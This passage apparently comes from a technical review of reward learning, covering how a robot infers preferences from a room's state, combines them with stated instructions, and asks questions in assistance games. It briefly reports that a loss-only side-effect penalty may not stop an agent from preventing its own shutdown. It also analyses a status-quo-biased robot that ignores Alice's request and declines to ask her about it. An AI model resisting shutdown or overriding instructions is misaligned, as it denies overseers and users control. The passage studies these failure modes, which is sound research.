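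Shah and colleagues repeated the other tests with the same uniform prior over starting positions. In the vase room and the toy-train room, RLSP gave broken vases a smaller negative weight, because Alice would never have come near a vase if she had started from many of the possible positions. The weight on carpets improved, falling from slightly positive to almost zero. With a known starting position, RLSP had relied on a few routes that happened to cross carpets, and the uniform prior added many that did not.

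In the battery room, with the uniform prior, RLSP oddly gave a slightly positive weight to the train losing its charge. It did so because Alice must have given the train its battery two steps before the robot arrived. If the train had started with very little charge, she must have let it run down first, although she could have supplied a battery sooner. The weight was small enough that the robot still delivered the battery in both versions of the task.

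They also tested RLSP with wrong assumptions about how long Alice had been acting. When it assumed too few steps, the robot earned less of the true reward. If Alice had taken only one or two actions, she could have been pursuing almost any goal, so RLSP learned little about hers. In the vase room from the worked example, the vase's average weight is 0.94 if Alice had five chances to break it. A robot that assumes she had only one chance gives it 0.31, as if it were a chair she could have put anywhere. If the weight on the box's place stayed at 0.94, the range of λ that works would shrink to between 0.94 and about 1.03.

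Assuming too many steps makes the robot more careful with vases. The effect is small in the worked example, where assuming ten steps raises the vase's weight from 0.94 to nearly 1, the highest value the robot considered. Assuming too many steps also makes the robot worse at inferring tasks, as it did with the apples. When the robot assumed a past of 100 steps in the battery room, the only explanation for s_0 was that Alice had waited until the 98th step to put the battery in the train, which hardly any reward function makes likely.

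Shah and colleagues conclude that when the horizon is wrong, the robot's performance falls gradually to what it would have been with the stated reward alone, so RLSP "does not hurt". This fairly describes their results, but the additive rule does not guarantee it. For example, the robot that leaves Alice's box where it is does worse than one that only follows her instructions. Shah and colleagues are more cautious about real settings, where people make long plans. If the assumed past covers only part of such a plan, they think the robot might infer bad rewards, and they do not know how serious that would be.

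Lindner and colleagues found that the assumed horizon matters less in Deep RLSP. The algorithm doesn't use Alice's starting state, so there is no fixed interval between that state and s_0 that could be set incorrectly.

### Putting the instructions into the prior

A designer might try to avoid adding the two rewards by treating Alice's instructions as evidence about her preferences. Shah and colleagues tried this with what they call the Bayesian method, which centres RLSP's Gaussian prior on θ_spec instead of zero and uses the inferred reward directly as θ_final.

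It turns out to be closely related to adding the rewards. RLSP stops adjusting the weights when the pull of the prior balances the gradient of the log-likelihood. If we write g(θ) for that gradient and σ for the standard deviation of the prior, then the two methods give

adding, with λ = 1: θ_final = θ_spec + σ²g(θ_Alice)

prior centred on the stated reward: θ_final = θ_spec + σ²g(θ_final)

Both methods start from the stated weights and add a correction based on s_0. They differ only in the weights at which they calculate the correction. The two corrections are the same for a vase that the instructions don't mention and whose survival is unrelated to the rest of the task.

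The two methods differ on the thing Alice wants changed. Suppose she asks for the chair to go on the right, and the stated reward gives a weight of −1 to having it on the left, where the robot found it. With σ = 1, adding the rewards gives the left side a final weight of −0.60, while the centred prior gives −0.40. Either robot will move the chair, but the one with the centred prior has a weaker preference for doing so. Its prior assumed that Alice had wanted the chair on the right all along, so finding the chair on the left led to a larger correction. A wider prior gives the evidence from s_0 more influence. The robot with the centred prior leaves the chair on the left once σ exceeds about 1.4, and the robot that adds the rewards does so once σ exceeds about 1.9.

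Shah and colleagues explain why this conflict was bound to remain. A prior centred on θ_spec implies that Alice was probably pursuing something close to the stated reward before the robot arrived. But she is probably asking for help because she wants some change to a state she has already arranged to suit herself, so the two rewards will differ in a predictable way. A designer can't move the prior elsewhere, because θ_final will not encourage the robot to do the task unless the prior gives θ_spec a high probability. The statistical method is sound, but it is used to infer what Alice was doing in the past, while her instructions are about what she wants next.

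The two methods performed very similarly in experiments that varied σ in the vase, toy-train and battery rooms and measured how much of the true reward the robot earned. The experiments also included robots that chose actions more randomly, because a robot that always takes the best action switches abruptly between plans as σ changes, which makes small differences hard to see. Adding the rewards looked slightly more robust. It is also more convenient, because it still works when the inferred and stated rewards use different features.

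*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) shows two other weaknesses of adding rewards: maximising the sum can produce an outcome that maximising either reward alone would not, and the larger reward can overwhelm the smaller.

### Separating Alice's errand from the conditions she wants kept

A different remedy is to change what goes into the sum. Some of what the robot infers from s_0 concerns Alice's own errand. She was heading for the black door, for example, which is irrelevant to a robot that she has sent to the purple one. Other parts concern conditions that she wants kept whatever anyone is doing, such as an intact vase. Shah and colleagues suggest splitting θ_Alice into θ_task for the errand and θ_frame for the conditions, and having the robot maximise

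θ_frame + λθ_spec

The name comes from the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI research that a description of an action has to specify what stays the same as well as what changes.

This helps with the box only if the weight on its current position goes to θ_task in the split. The robot then has no reason to leave the box alone, and any positive λ below 3.13 makes it move the box and spare the vase. Even with a vase weight of 0.2, any positive λ below 0.67 has the same effect. If the weight goes to θ_frame instead, the robot is as reluctant to move the box as before.

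The robot can't separate θ_task from θ_frame using one snapshot, because Alice's behaviour depends only on their sum. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest three ways to distinguish them. The robot could learn from several people who have different tasks but share frame conditions, or from one person whose tasks change over time. Alternatively, the designer could assume that the frame conditions have a different form from the task, such as strict constraints, and have the robot learn them separately.

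Suppose the robot has snapshots of Alice's room from ten different days. The vase is whole in all of them, while the chair is on the left in some and on the right in others. If the robot infers a single θ_frame for all ten days and a separate θ_task for each day, it can attribute the intact vase to the frame conditions and the chair's position to whatever Alice was doing that day. This would also solve the problem of the ten chairs whose slight inferred weights together outweighed the vase. The robot still needs an assumption that favours small task weights. Without one, it could move the vase's weight from θ_frame to every day's θ_task and explain the snapshots equally well.

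The closest experiments use records of whole routes instead of snapshots. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed the problem of finding a constraint that holds across different tasks. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The method assumes the robot knows each task's reward. It looks for high-reward actions that the demonstrator could have taken but didn't, and infers that a constraint forbade them.

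Kim and colleagues warn that methods that learn constraints from demonstrations of only one task tend to forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. This resembles status quo bias, but applies to behaviour instead of the state of a room. Their remedy is to learn from several tasks together. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where the robot could pass through walls with a penalty and the learner had to work out from demonstrations where the walls were. A constraint learned from one task included imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them also failed. When the learner used the data from all ten tasks together, it recovered approximately the right walls.

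This can take a lot of variety. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, identifying a constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and the constraint must have kept each expert from a higher reward. A room with 100 states and five actions would need 500 policies. They also prove that if new tasks come from the same distribution as the observed ones, a learner that has seen enough tasks will do well on average, even without identifying the constraint everywhere.

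Alice's robot would usually not know what reward each person in the house was pursuing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method by Lindner and others that works without this information. The method treats any unseen behaviour as unsafe and allows the robot only combinations of the routes people have demonstrated. Kim and colleagues object that a robot restricted to replaying old behaviour may do extremely badly on a new task, which is a serious drawback if its job is to change something.

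*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Syed Shah, not Rohin Shah, with Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) attempts the split more directly. Its algorithm, MOCI, received 20 unlabelled routes across a six-by-six grid, half from an agent that liked grass and half from one that liked rocks. Neither agent could enter water. MOCI sorts the routes into groups, estimates a set of preferences for each group, and marks an unvisited square as forbidden if this makes the observed routes sufficiently more likely. It learned both agents' preferences and marked the water as forbidden.

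MOCI also marked as forbidden some ordinary squares that neither agent had visited. Over 50 runs, an average of 87% of the squares it marked were really forbidden. A version that assumed only one kind of agent reached 86%, so separating the two sets of preferences hardly improved the constraints. MOCI also needs to know in advance how many kinds of agent there are, and it handles only absolute prohibitions. Prohibitions have one advantage over weights, because a robot that may never break a vase will spare it whatever the value of λ. But if the robot wrongly concludes that it may never move the box, it won't carry out Alice's request at any value of λ.

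*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason to combine tasks. In its experiments, estimates from a single task could get a preference backwards in states the task did not cover, and pooling the tasks could correct this. The method relies on tasks that differ enough from one another, and it was tested only in synthetic environments, where the true rewards were known.

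Even a long and varied record would leave some status quo bias in θ_frame. If nobody in the house can lift a heavy box, it will stay in the hallway whatever people are doing, so a robot that looks for what stays the same across tasks will infer that people want it kept there.

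## Combining an inferred and a stated reward that contradict each other

Suppose Alice asks the robot to take the box from her hallway to the cellar, but the robot has inferred from s_0 that she likes the box where it is. At least one of the two rewards doesn't match what she wants now. If the robot adds them, the designer has to choose how much weight to give each without knowing which one is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for a way to combine the rewards that would leave the robot suitably unsure, so that it could avoid irreversible actions until it knew more.

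In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she has nearly always eaten cake. A method that learns from her words will infer with high confidence that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her behaviour will infer with high confidence that she prefers cake. She may have said toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat more healthily but give in to cake in weak moments. The robot can't tell which explanation is right, but it can tell that one of the methods relies on a bad assumption.

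### Multiplying the evidence

The usual way to combine two pieces of evidence is Bayes' rule, which multiplies their likelihoods:

p(θ | both) ∝ p(θ) × p(first piece | θ) × p(second piece | θ)

This assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent given θ. Suppose Alice's words are nine times as likely if she prefers toast as if she prefers cake, and her past meals favour toast just as strongly. Together they favour toast by 81 to 1. The robot is right to be this confident if it correctly models how Alice's preferences lead to both her words and her meals.

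Now suppose the evidence conflicts. In this made-up example, the robot starts out considering it equally likely that Alice prefers toast, cake or pasta.

| | Prefers toast | Prefers cake | Prefers pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of what she said | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Chance of what she ate | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Belief after multiplying | 15.5% | 15.5% | 69% |

The robot concludes that she probably wants pasta, which she has neither asked for nor eaten. The arithmetic is correct, but the two figures of 0.0001 are too low. They mean that someone who prefers cake would ask for toast only once in 10,000 times, even though she might ask for it to impress her friends. If both figures were 0.1, the probability would be just under 50% each for toast and cake, and about 0.2% for pasta.

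Better models of human error would solve the problem, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues think getting such a model exactly right is very hard. So they wanted a method that still works when a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that combining sources helps when the models are right. They describe a source's ambiguity by which reward functions even unlimited data from it could not distinguish. Suppose Alice either cares about the vase or doesn't, and wants the chair either on the left or on the right. If one source reveals only her attitude to the vase and another only her wishes about the chair, each can separate possibilities that the other can't. Skalse and colleagues call such sources incomparable and prove that two incomparable sources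 together are always less ambiguous than either alone.

The theorem assumes that the learner correctly models how the data arise, in which case the true reward fits both sources. When Alice asks for toast and eats cake, there may be no reward function that fits both her request and her choice under the robot's models. Skalse and colleagues leave wrong models to future work, so their theorem applies to sources that each provide information the other lacks, but not to sources that contradict each other.

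### Four requirements

Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that the robot has to act while it is still unsure what Alice wants. A household robot, for example, should be able to bake a cake before it has learned how its owner likes the walls painted. They therefore argue that the robot should consider a range of reward functions wide enough to include what Alice wants but narrow enough for it to do something useful, and they set out four requirements for this range.

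The robot should allow for errors in individual weights. If the two rewards disagree about both the vase and the chair, the inferred reward might be right about the vase and the stated reward right about the chair. The range should therefore include every reward function that takes each weight from one of the two rewards. There are four such functions if the rewards disagree on two features, and over a million if they disagree on twenty.

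The combination should also include trade-offs between the two rewards. Suppose Alice's assistant can book her a 9-hour flight for $1, a 5-hour flight for $2, a 2-hour flight for $6 or a 1-hour flight for $9. She says she wants the shortest flight, which the assistant represents as valuing an hour at $9. She has usually chosen cheap flights in the past, which it represents as valuing an hour at about 11 cents. The stated reward leads to the 1-hour flight and the inferred reward to the 9-hour flight. But if an hour is worth $1 to her, the $2 flight is best, and if an hour is worth $2, the $6 flight is best. The assistant should allow that any of the four flights could be best for her and check with her before booking.

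The third requirement is that the robot be confident about any behaviour on which the two rewards agree. If both rewards lead the robot to use soap when it washes the dishes, every reward function in the range should too, even if the two rewards disagree about everything else. Weaker versions apply only when the two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every respect, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect to be uncommon in real situations.

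Finally, the range should be balanced, with the behaviour of each input appearing about equally often. Otherwise the robot will preserve one option and neglect the other.

A robot can't fully satisfy both the first and third requirements. The more it trusts the two rewards where they agree, the less protection it has if both are wrong. This matters for status quo bias. Suppose the robot has inferred from s_0 that Alice likes the heavy box where it is, and she forgets to mention the box when she gives the robot a different job. Both rewards then lead the robot to leave the box alone, although neither is good evidence that she wants it there.

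### How adding rewards can lose what both preserve

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also show that a robot maximising the sum of two rewards can destroy something it would have preserved under either reward alone. In their example, the robot must move to one of three states and then stay there. Each state has three features, the third of which we can imagine as an intact vase. The first reward gives the first feature a weight of 1, the second reward gives the second feature a weight of 1, and neither gives the vase any weight.

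| State | First feature | Second feature | Intact vase | Sum of the two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 |

The first reward alone leads the robot to A and the second alone leads it to B, and the vase is intact in both. Their sum leads it to C, where the vase is broken. Changing the relative weights of the two rewards rarely helps, because C has the highest total whenever one point of the first reward is worth between one-ninth of a point and nine points of the second.

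Whether C is a mistake depends on why the vase is intact in both A and B. If that is a coincidence, C is a good compromise, since it satisfies both rewards almost completely. But designers often choose a reward by checking that it leads to good behaviour in a particular environment. In that case, both rewards may lead to an intact vase because somebody wanted one, even though neither reward refers to the vase.

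### Mixing behaviour

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), that relies on this second interpretation. It mixes the behaviour the two rewards lead to, instead of mixing their weights.

The algorithm first draws a random number b between 0 and 1. It then simulates a set of routes, each by a noisily rational agent that pursues the first reward with probability b and otherwise the second. Next, it uses inverse reinforcement learning to fit a single reward function to all the routes, as if one person had taken them. An agent with this fitted reward reproduces the average features of the whole set. The algorithm repeats this process many times with a new b each time, and the fitted rewards make up the range of rewards the robot considers possible.

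For example, if seven of ten simulated routes end with a cake and three with toast, the reward is fitted to someone who makes cake 70% of the time. Multiplying one of the inputs by ten makes little difference if the simulated agents already make few mistakes. The designer no longer needs an exchange rate, but must choose how b is distributed and how noisy the agents are.

In the example with three states, every simulated route ends in A or B if the agents make no mistakes, so the vase stays intact under every fitted reward. MIRD therefore satisfies the strong version of the third requirement. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also prove that acting on a fitted reward never scores lower by the true reward than acting on the worse of the two inputs, as long as the agent is as noisy as the simulated ones. For example, if the behaviour under one input scores 10 points by Alice's true reward and the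 behaviour under the other scores 2, a seven-to-three mixture of the two scores 7.6, and no mixture scores less than 2.

They describe this as the best possible bound, but it is weak when one input leads the robot to do nothing. In the example where Alice sends the robot to the purple door, the detour around the vase earned 5 points by her true reward and the route through the vase earned minus 11. Suppose her instructions are complete this time and lead to the detour, while the inferred reward leads the robot to stand still and earn nothing. The bound then guarantees only that the robot will earn at least zero, which is what it would earn if it were switched off.

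The result is worse if the instructions omit the vase. One input reward then earns −11 and the other earns 0, so every fitted reward earns between −11 and 0. No fitted reward leads to the detour, because neither input does. Adding the two rewards instead would lead to the detour with a suitable λ.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also describe a variant, MIRD-IF, which simulates agents that pursue any feature-by-feature combination of the two rewards. One combination takes the weight on the purple door from the instructions and the weight on the vase from the inferred reward, so it leads to the detour. However, MIRD-IF does not always preserve what both inputs agree on, and its results can be worse than either input because some of the combinations may themselves be worse than both.

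The flight example shows another weakness of MIRD. If half the simulated routes take the $1 flight and half take the $9 flight, the fitted reward has to score both above the two flights in between. A weighted sum of cost and hours can do this only if both weights are positive, as if Alice liked spending money and sitting on planes. This reward reproduces the mixture for the four flights on offer, but it would give a new $20 flight lasting 15 hours the highest score. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that a reward needs to be right about more than behaviour if the robot will use it in a new environment.

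The table shows how some of the compared methods meet the four requirements. The Gaussian method treats each input as the true reward plus random error and multiplies the likelihoods.

| Method | Errors in individual weights | Trade-offs in between | What both inputs agree on | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the rewards | No | No | Only if all behaviour matches | No |
| Gaussian | Yes | Yes | No | No |
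| MIRD | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if every combination of weights leads to the same behaviour | Yes |

### Stopping before an option disappears

A robot with a range of possible rewards also needs a rule for acting on them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues adapted one from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, who proposed a method called attainable utility preservation. It gives the agent a task and a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each action, the method compares how much the agent could still earn under every auxiliary reward after taking that action with how much it could earn after doing nothing. The agent's reward for a step is then

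task reward − λ × total change in what it could earn under the auxiliary rewards

with the total scaled to a standard size. Breaking a vase reduces what the agent could earn under any reward that involves an intact vase, so it brings a large penalty. The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble what people want. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated ones were enough for the agent to avoid side effects.

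This method also tends to make the agent do nothing. In those worlds, the episode ended when the agent reached the goal, and the agent could get no more reward after that. So when λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is working, with a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes happen in the long run.

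Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random auxiliary rewards with the combined range of possible rewards, and counted only decreases in what the agent could earn. They also moved the penalty. In the original method it is part of the reward, so an agent that looks ahead will avoid any plan that ends in a large penalty, including the harmless early steps. In the modified version, the agent works out the value Q(s, a) of each action as if there were no penalty, and then picks the action with the highest

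Q(s, a) − λ × average loss caused by action a

It can therefore start on a plan and stop just before the step that would destroy an option.

Suppose a robot has one piece of dough, which it can turn into a cake or into toast, and thinks Alice is equally likely to want either. The food she wants is worth 1 point for each step it is ready, so baking now earns 10 points if the robot guesses right, and baking one step later earns 9. On average, baking a cake now is worth 5 points and waiting is worth 4.5. But if Alice wants toast, baking the cake loses the 9 points the robot could still have earned by waiting, for an average loss of 4.5. With λ = 1, baking scores 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 and waiting scores 4.5, so the robot waits. It would bake immediately only if λ were below about 0.11.

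If the robot had flour instead, it would make the dough straight away, because cake and toast both need dough. It could then ask Alice which she wants.

Because the modified rule counts only decreases, it may not stop an agent from preventing its own shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch test showed that a penalty on losses alone can have this problem, which is why Turner and colleagues had penalised increases as well. The robot also doesn't foresee the penalty, so it may start a job and leave it half finished.

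### Flour, dough, cake and toast

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested seven ways of combining rewards in a small simulated kitchen, using the modified rule and five random seeds. The agent can turn flour into either dough or pasta, and dough into either cake or avocado toast. It can't undo any of these steps.

In one test, the first reward gave 3 points for cake and 1 for pasta, and the second gave 3 points for toast and 1 for pasta. The correct behaviour depends on whether it matters more to allow for mistakes in individual weights or to trust what the two rewards agree on. If the weights of 3 on cake and toast could both be mistakes, Alice may want pasta, and the robot should keep the flour. But neither reward alone would lead the robot to make pasta, so a robot that trusts this agreement should make dough. The robot kept the flour under the Gaussian method and MIRD-IF, and made dough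 under MIRD. Adding the rewards left it with only one reward function, so it made cake or toast without keeping any option open.

In another test, the kitchen already contained a cake, which a person had probably made. From this state, RLSP inferred a weight of about 0.1 on cakes and almost zero on everything else. The stated reward gave 1 point for a cake. Making another cake would therefore increase both rewards, and the agent made one under six of the seven methods.

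With the Gaussian method, the robot did not bake a cake, because Alice might dislike them. The method averaged the two weights to get 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a chance of about 22% that the true weight is negative. The standard deviation depended on the error size the designers chose, so it would have been the same however well the two rewards agreed. If they had assumed an error of 0.2 for each input instead of 1, the chance of a negative weight would have been negligible.

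In the last test, one reward gave 1 point for toast, and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 points for cake. The robot was supposed to make dough and then stop. Adding the rewards always led to toast, because its reward was larger. The robot made toast least often with MIRD and MIRD-IF. MIRD did slightly better than MIRD-IF, because two of the four combinations of weights lead to toast and only one leads to cake.

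However, both versions of MIRD sometimes did nothing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues explain that if all the simulated routes in a set happen to make toast, the fitted reward may penalise cake and dough instead of giving them no weight, so the robot avoids making dough. The tests drew b from a distribution in which values near 0 and 1 are the most likely, so about 35% of sets of ten routes would come entirely from one of the two rewards. MIRD can therefore favour the present state of the kitchen even when neither input reward does.

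Nobody has yet tested MIRD on a conflict that matters for status quo bias, between a reward from RLSP that favours leaving things alone and an instruction to change them. In these tests, the only reward inferred from the state agreed with the stated reward, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues wrote all the conflicting rewards by hand. They also did not test whether the combined beliefs help a robot choose good questions, which is the main purpose of the second requirement. MIRD would also be slow in a realistic environment, since it has to run inverse reinforcement learning again for every reward function it adds to the range.

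### Newer combinations of words and actions

More recent methods combine other kinds of evidence, and most assume that the sources complement each other. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations and instructions such as "Stay away" to teach a robot arm to hand over a coffee mug. A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the person meant, for example that the robot should stay away from the laptop. It then marks which of 19 measurements of the scene are relevant. Training penalises the reward function if changing an irrelevant measurement changes its output.

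The method performed up to 15% better than earlier ones that combined language with demonstrations, and it needed up to 4.7 times less data. In a test with six simple preferences, the language model recovered the intended instruction in 76.4% of cases. Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on 1,200 demonstrations by two experts on a real robot arm. Without further training, it led to better routes than the earlier method.

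A similar filter might stop a robot from giving weight to ten chairs that nobody mentioned. But it could also remove the main benefit of learning from the state of a room. If Alice asks the robot to go to the purple door, a language model might mark the vase as irrelevant because she didn't mention it, and the robot would then learn to ignore the vase. The demonstrations in *Masked IRL* illustrated the instructions paired with them, so the experiments don't show what happens when a person's words and actions conflict.

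*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines spoken remarks with physical corrections, as when someone turns the steering wheel and says to stay away from the cones. A language model estimates how much the remark should change each reward weight and gives a confidence score for that estimate. The algorithm then multiplies the likelihoods of the remark and the correction. If the two conflict, the result depends on the confidence score. Suppose the remark implies raising a weight by 2 and the correction implies lowering it by 3. With illustrative settings, the weight rises by 1.95 if the score is very high and falls by 2.95 if it is very low.

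This works well if the confidence scores are accurate, which Abi Nader and colleagues list among their assumptions. In a study with 15 people, a simulated car learned the right preferences more accurately from remarks and corrections together than from either alone. But the researchers had first shown each person how the car should drive, so the person's remarks and corrections had the same aim. A language model that gave a wrong answer a high confidence score would cause the problem that MIRD was meant to solve.

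In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what happens when one source is wrong. Their method multiplies the likelihoods of four kinds of simulated feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two attempts, ratings, and decisions to stop the agent. They corrupted one kind at a time, for example by making the simulated person noisier than the model assumed. In two grid worlds, the agent kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupt. When the demonstrations were corrupt, it kept only 38% in one world and 50% in the other, although an agent that learned from corrupt demonstrations alone kept only 19% and 10%.

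Multiplying likelihoods can therefore work despite a faulty source if enough other evidence outweighs it. In these worlds the agent had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops, but only one demonstration. Alice's robot has far less evidence, with one room and perhaps one instruction. RLSP also works by reconstructing demonstrations from the room, so if its model of Alice is wrong, the errors will be in the demonstrations, the kind of evidence that did the most damage in Baur and colleagues' tests.

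## Using the inferred reward as a first belief and learning more while acting

A designer who adds or mixes two rewards uses all the evidence before the robot starts work. But Alice stays in the house and will keep showing and telling the robot what she wants. Shah therefore proposes using what the robot infers from the room as only a first belief. This proposal is based on a model called the assistance game.

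### One reward, known to one player

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on parameters θ that only the person knows. The robot always tries to maximise the person's reward, and only its belief about θ changes. So a robot that watches Alice in the morning and infers that she wants coffee should help her get it, rather than want some for itself.

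The game starts with a random draw from a joint distribution over the first state and θ. The robot knows this distribution, so when it sees s_0 it can work out

p(θ | s_0) ∝ p(θ) × p(s_0 | θ)

RLSP calculates the last factor, so Shah's proposal fits into the game without new methods. If the designer treated s_0 and θ as unrelated, the robot would learn nothing from the room. The game needs a full distribution over θ. RLSP normally returns a single best value, but its slower sampling version can supply the distribution.

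Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so it doesn't matter how the robot came to that belief. A robot that is 94% sure about the vase because it found the vase whole should act the same as one that is 94% sure because Alice mentioned it.

On the podcast TalkRL, Shah introduces the argument of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) by describing a system with two modules, one that works out what people want and one that does it. Once the first module passes on a fixed reward, the second has no reason to ask Alice anything, because no answer could change the reward it maximises. In an assistance game, a single policy both learns and acts, so the robot has reason to ask whenever the answer might change what it does next, and to put off irreversible steps until it knows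 more.

### People who know that a robot is learning from them

Alice may also behave differently once she has a robot to teach. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.51. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, which are worth 1.02 points, slightly more than the 1 point she would get from one of each. A robot that expects her to work as if she were alone can conclude only that θ is above 0.5, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 points to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 points, but a robot that understands what she is signalling makes 50 of each, worth 50 points.

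Before the robot arrived, Alice had nobody to teach, so RLSP is right to treat the room as the result of her pursuing her own goals. Once the robot arrives, it needs a different model of her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that a person's best action in such a game generally depends on what the robot believes, so the robot can interpret an action only if it has a model of the person's whole strategy. For example, if Alice knows that the robot thinks she values a box highly, she will probably ask more firmly when she wants it removed.

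### A request against a confident belief

Suppose a box has stood in Alice's hallway through five collection days. Each time, she could have put it out for the refuse collectors, but could not have got it back once they took it. The arithmetic is the same as for the vase that survived five chances to break. If the robot starts by treating all three possibilities as equally likely, it becomes 94% sure that Alice wants the box to stay, with 6% left for indifference and 0.07% for wanting it gone.

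Now she asks the robot to put the box out. She might do so even if she wanted to keep it, perhaps because she has confused it with another box. The table shows the robot's belief after each request, using made-up probabilities that she would ask.

| | Wants it to stay | Indifferent | Wants it gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief from the hallway | 94% | 6% | 0.07% |
| Chance that she would ask | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
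| Belief after one request | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Belief after two requests | 13% | 84% | 3% |
| Belief after three requests | 1% | 93% | 6% |

Each step with the box in the hallway is worth 1 point to Alice if she wants it to stay and −1 if she wants it gone. After her first request, the robot still values the box's presence at 0.59 points per step on average, so it leaves the box where it is. This value falls to 0.10 after the second request and drops below zero only after the third.

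The robot has applied Bayes' rule correctly and still shows status quo bias. Her request favours "gone" over "stay" by 18 to 1, but the hallway had favoured "stay" over "gone" by about 1,400 to 1. The hallway figure is unreliable because it ignores the effort of moving the box. If the box is heavy, the robot should start from roughly equal odds. After one request it would then assign a 62% probability to her wanting the box gone and 3% to her wanting it to stay, and it would put the box out at once.

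One precaution would be to limit how much evidence from the room alone can count against "gone", so that it stays at least one-eighteenth as likely as "stay". A single request would then be enough to make "gone" the more likely of the two. The robot would be almost as careful with the vase, whose average weight would fall from 0.94 to about 0.84, and Alice is unlikely to ask anyone to break it.

### Acting, waiting and asking

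The collectors won't bring the box back, so the robot should also consider what it might learn before it acts. Suppose ten steps remain. The robot can put the box out now, wait one step to see whether Alice repeats her request, or spend that step asking her whether she wants the box gone for good. We assume she answers truthfully. The table gives the expected points from each choice after her first request, before subtracting any points for bothering her.

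| Collection days the box had survived | Put it out now | Wait one step | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Two | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Five | 0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

If the box arrived today, the robot has no evidence against the request and should do as Alice says. Asking a question first would lose more through delay than it gained, even if the question itself carried no penalty.

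After two collection days and the request, the robot assigns a probability of 15% to "stay", 61% to indifference and 24% to "gone". Asking saves a box she wants to keep, worth 10 points, but leaves a box she wants gone in place for one more step. Waiting is a little worse than asking because she might repeat a mistaken request or fail to repeat a real one. The robot should ask if the time and annoyance of the question take away less than about 0.28 points for her.

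After five days, asking gains only 0.07 points over leaving the box alone, so a robot that deducts even a small amount for interrupting Alice will neither move the box nor ask about it. An overconfident first belief therefore makes the robot ignore the request and also conclude that asking, which would expose the mistake, isn't worth her time.

### Putting rooms and words into one formula

The robot needs some way to decide how much a request should count. Jeon and colleagues treat every kind of evidence as a choice c from a set of options C, and write its probability as

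p(c | r) = exp(β × reward of c) / Σ exp(β × reward of each option in C)

where r is the reward function and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. For this to work, each option needs a translation into behaviour that r can score. An instruction translates into all the routes that comply with it. Switching the robot off translates into what it had done so far followed by standing still, and the alternative is whatever it was about to do. A state translates into the pasts that could have led to it.

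The robot combines several pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, as in Bayes' rule, with a separate β for each kind. The usual assumption that the pieces are independent fails for a heavy box, because its weight explains both why Alice left it there and why she is now asking for help.

The formula can also replace the made-up probabilities for Alice's request. Suppose she either asks for the box to go or says nothing, in which case it stays for ten more steps. With β = 0.3, she asks with probability 0.047 if she wants the box to stay, 0.5 if she is indifferent and 0.95 if she wants it gone. These values are close to the figures above. With β = 1, the noise level that RLSP uses for her actions, she would ask for the box's removal about once in 22,000 times if she wanted it to stay, so a single request outweighs five collection days. The request begins to outweigh them at a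 β of about 0.72.

So β now largely sets the balance between the two rewards, as λ did when the designer added them. Unlike λ, which only converts between two scales, β describes something about people that researchers can measure, such as how often they regret or withdraw a request.

A robot can also counter status quo bias by considering what else Alice could have said. Jeon and colleagues use the example of the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot could comply by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Similarly, a robot can reason that someone who wants nothing changed has little reason to ask for help. Jeon and colleagues would also treat Alice's choice of how to communicate as evidence. If she switches the robot off when she could have corrected it, she probably thought stopping it was better.

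### Taking a stated reward as a clue

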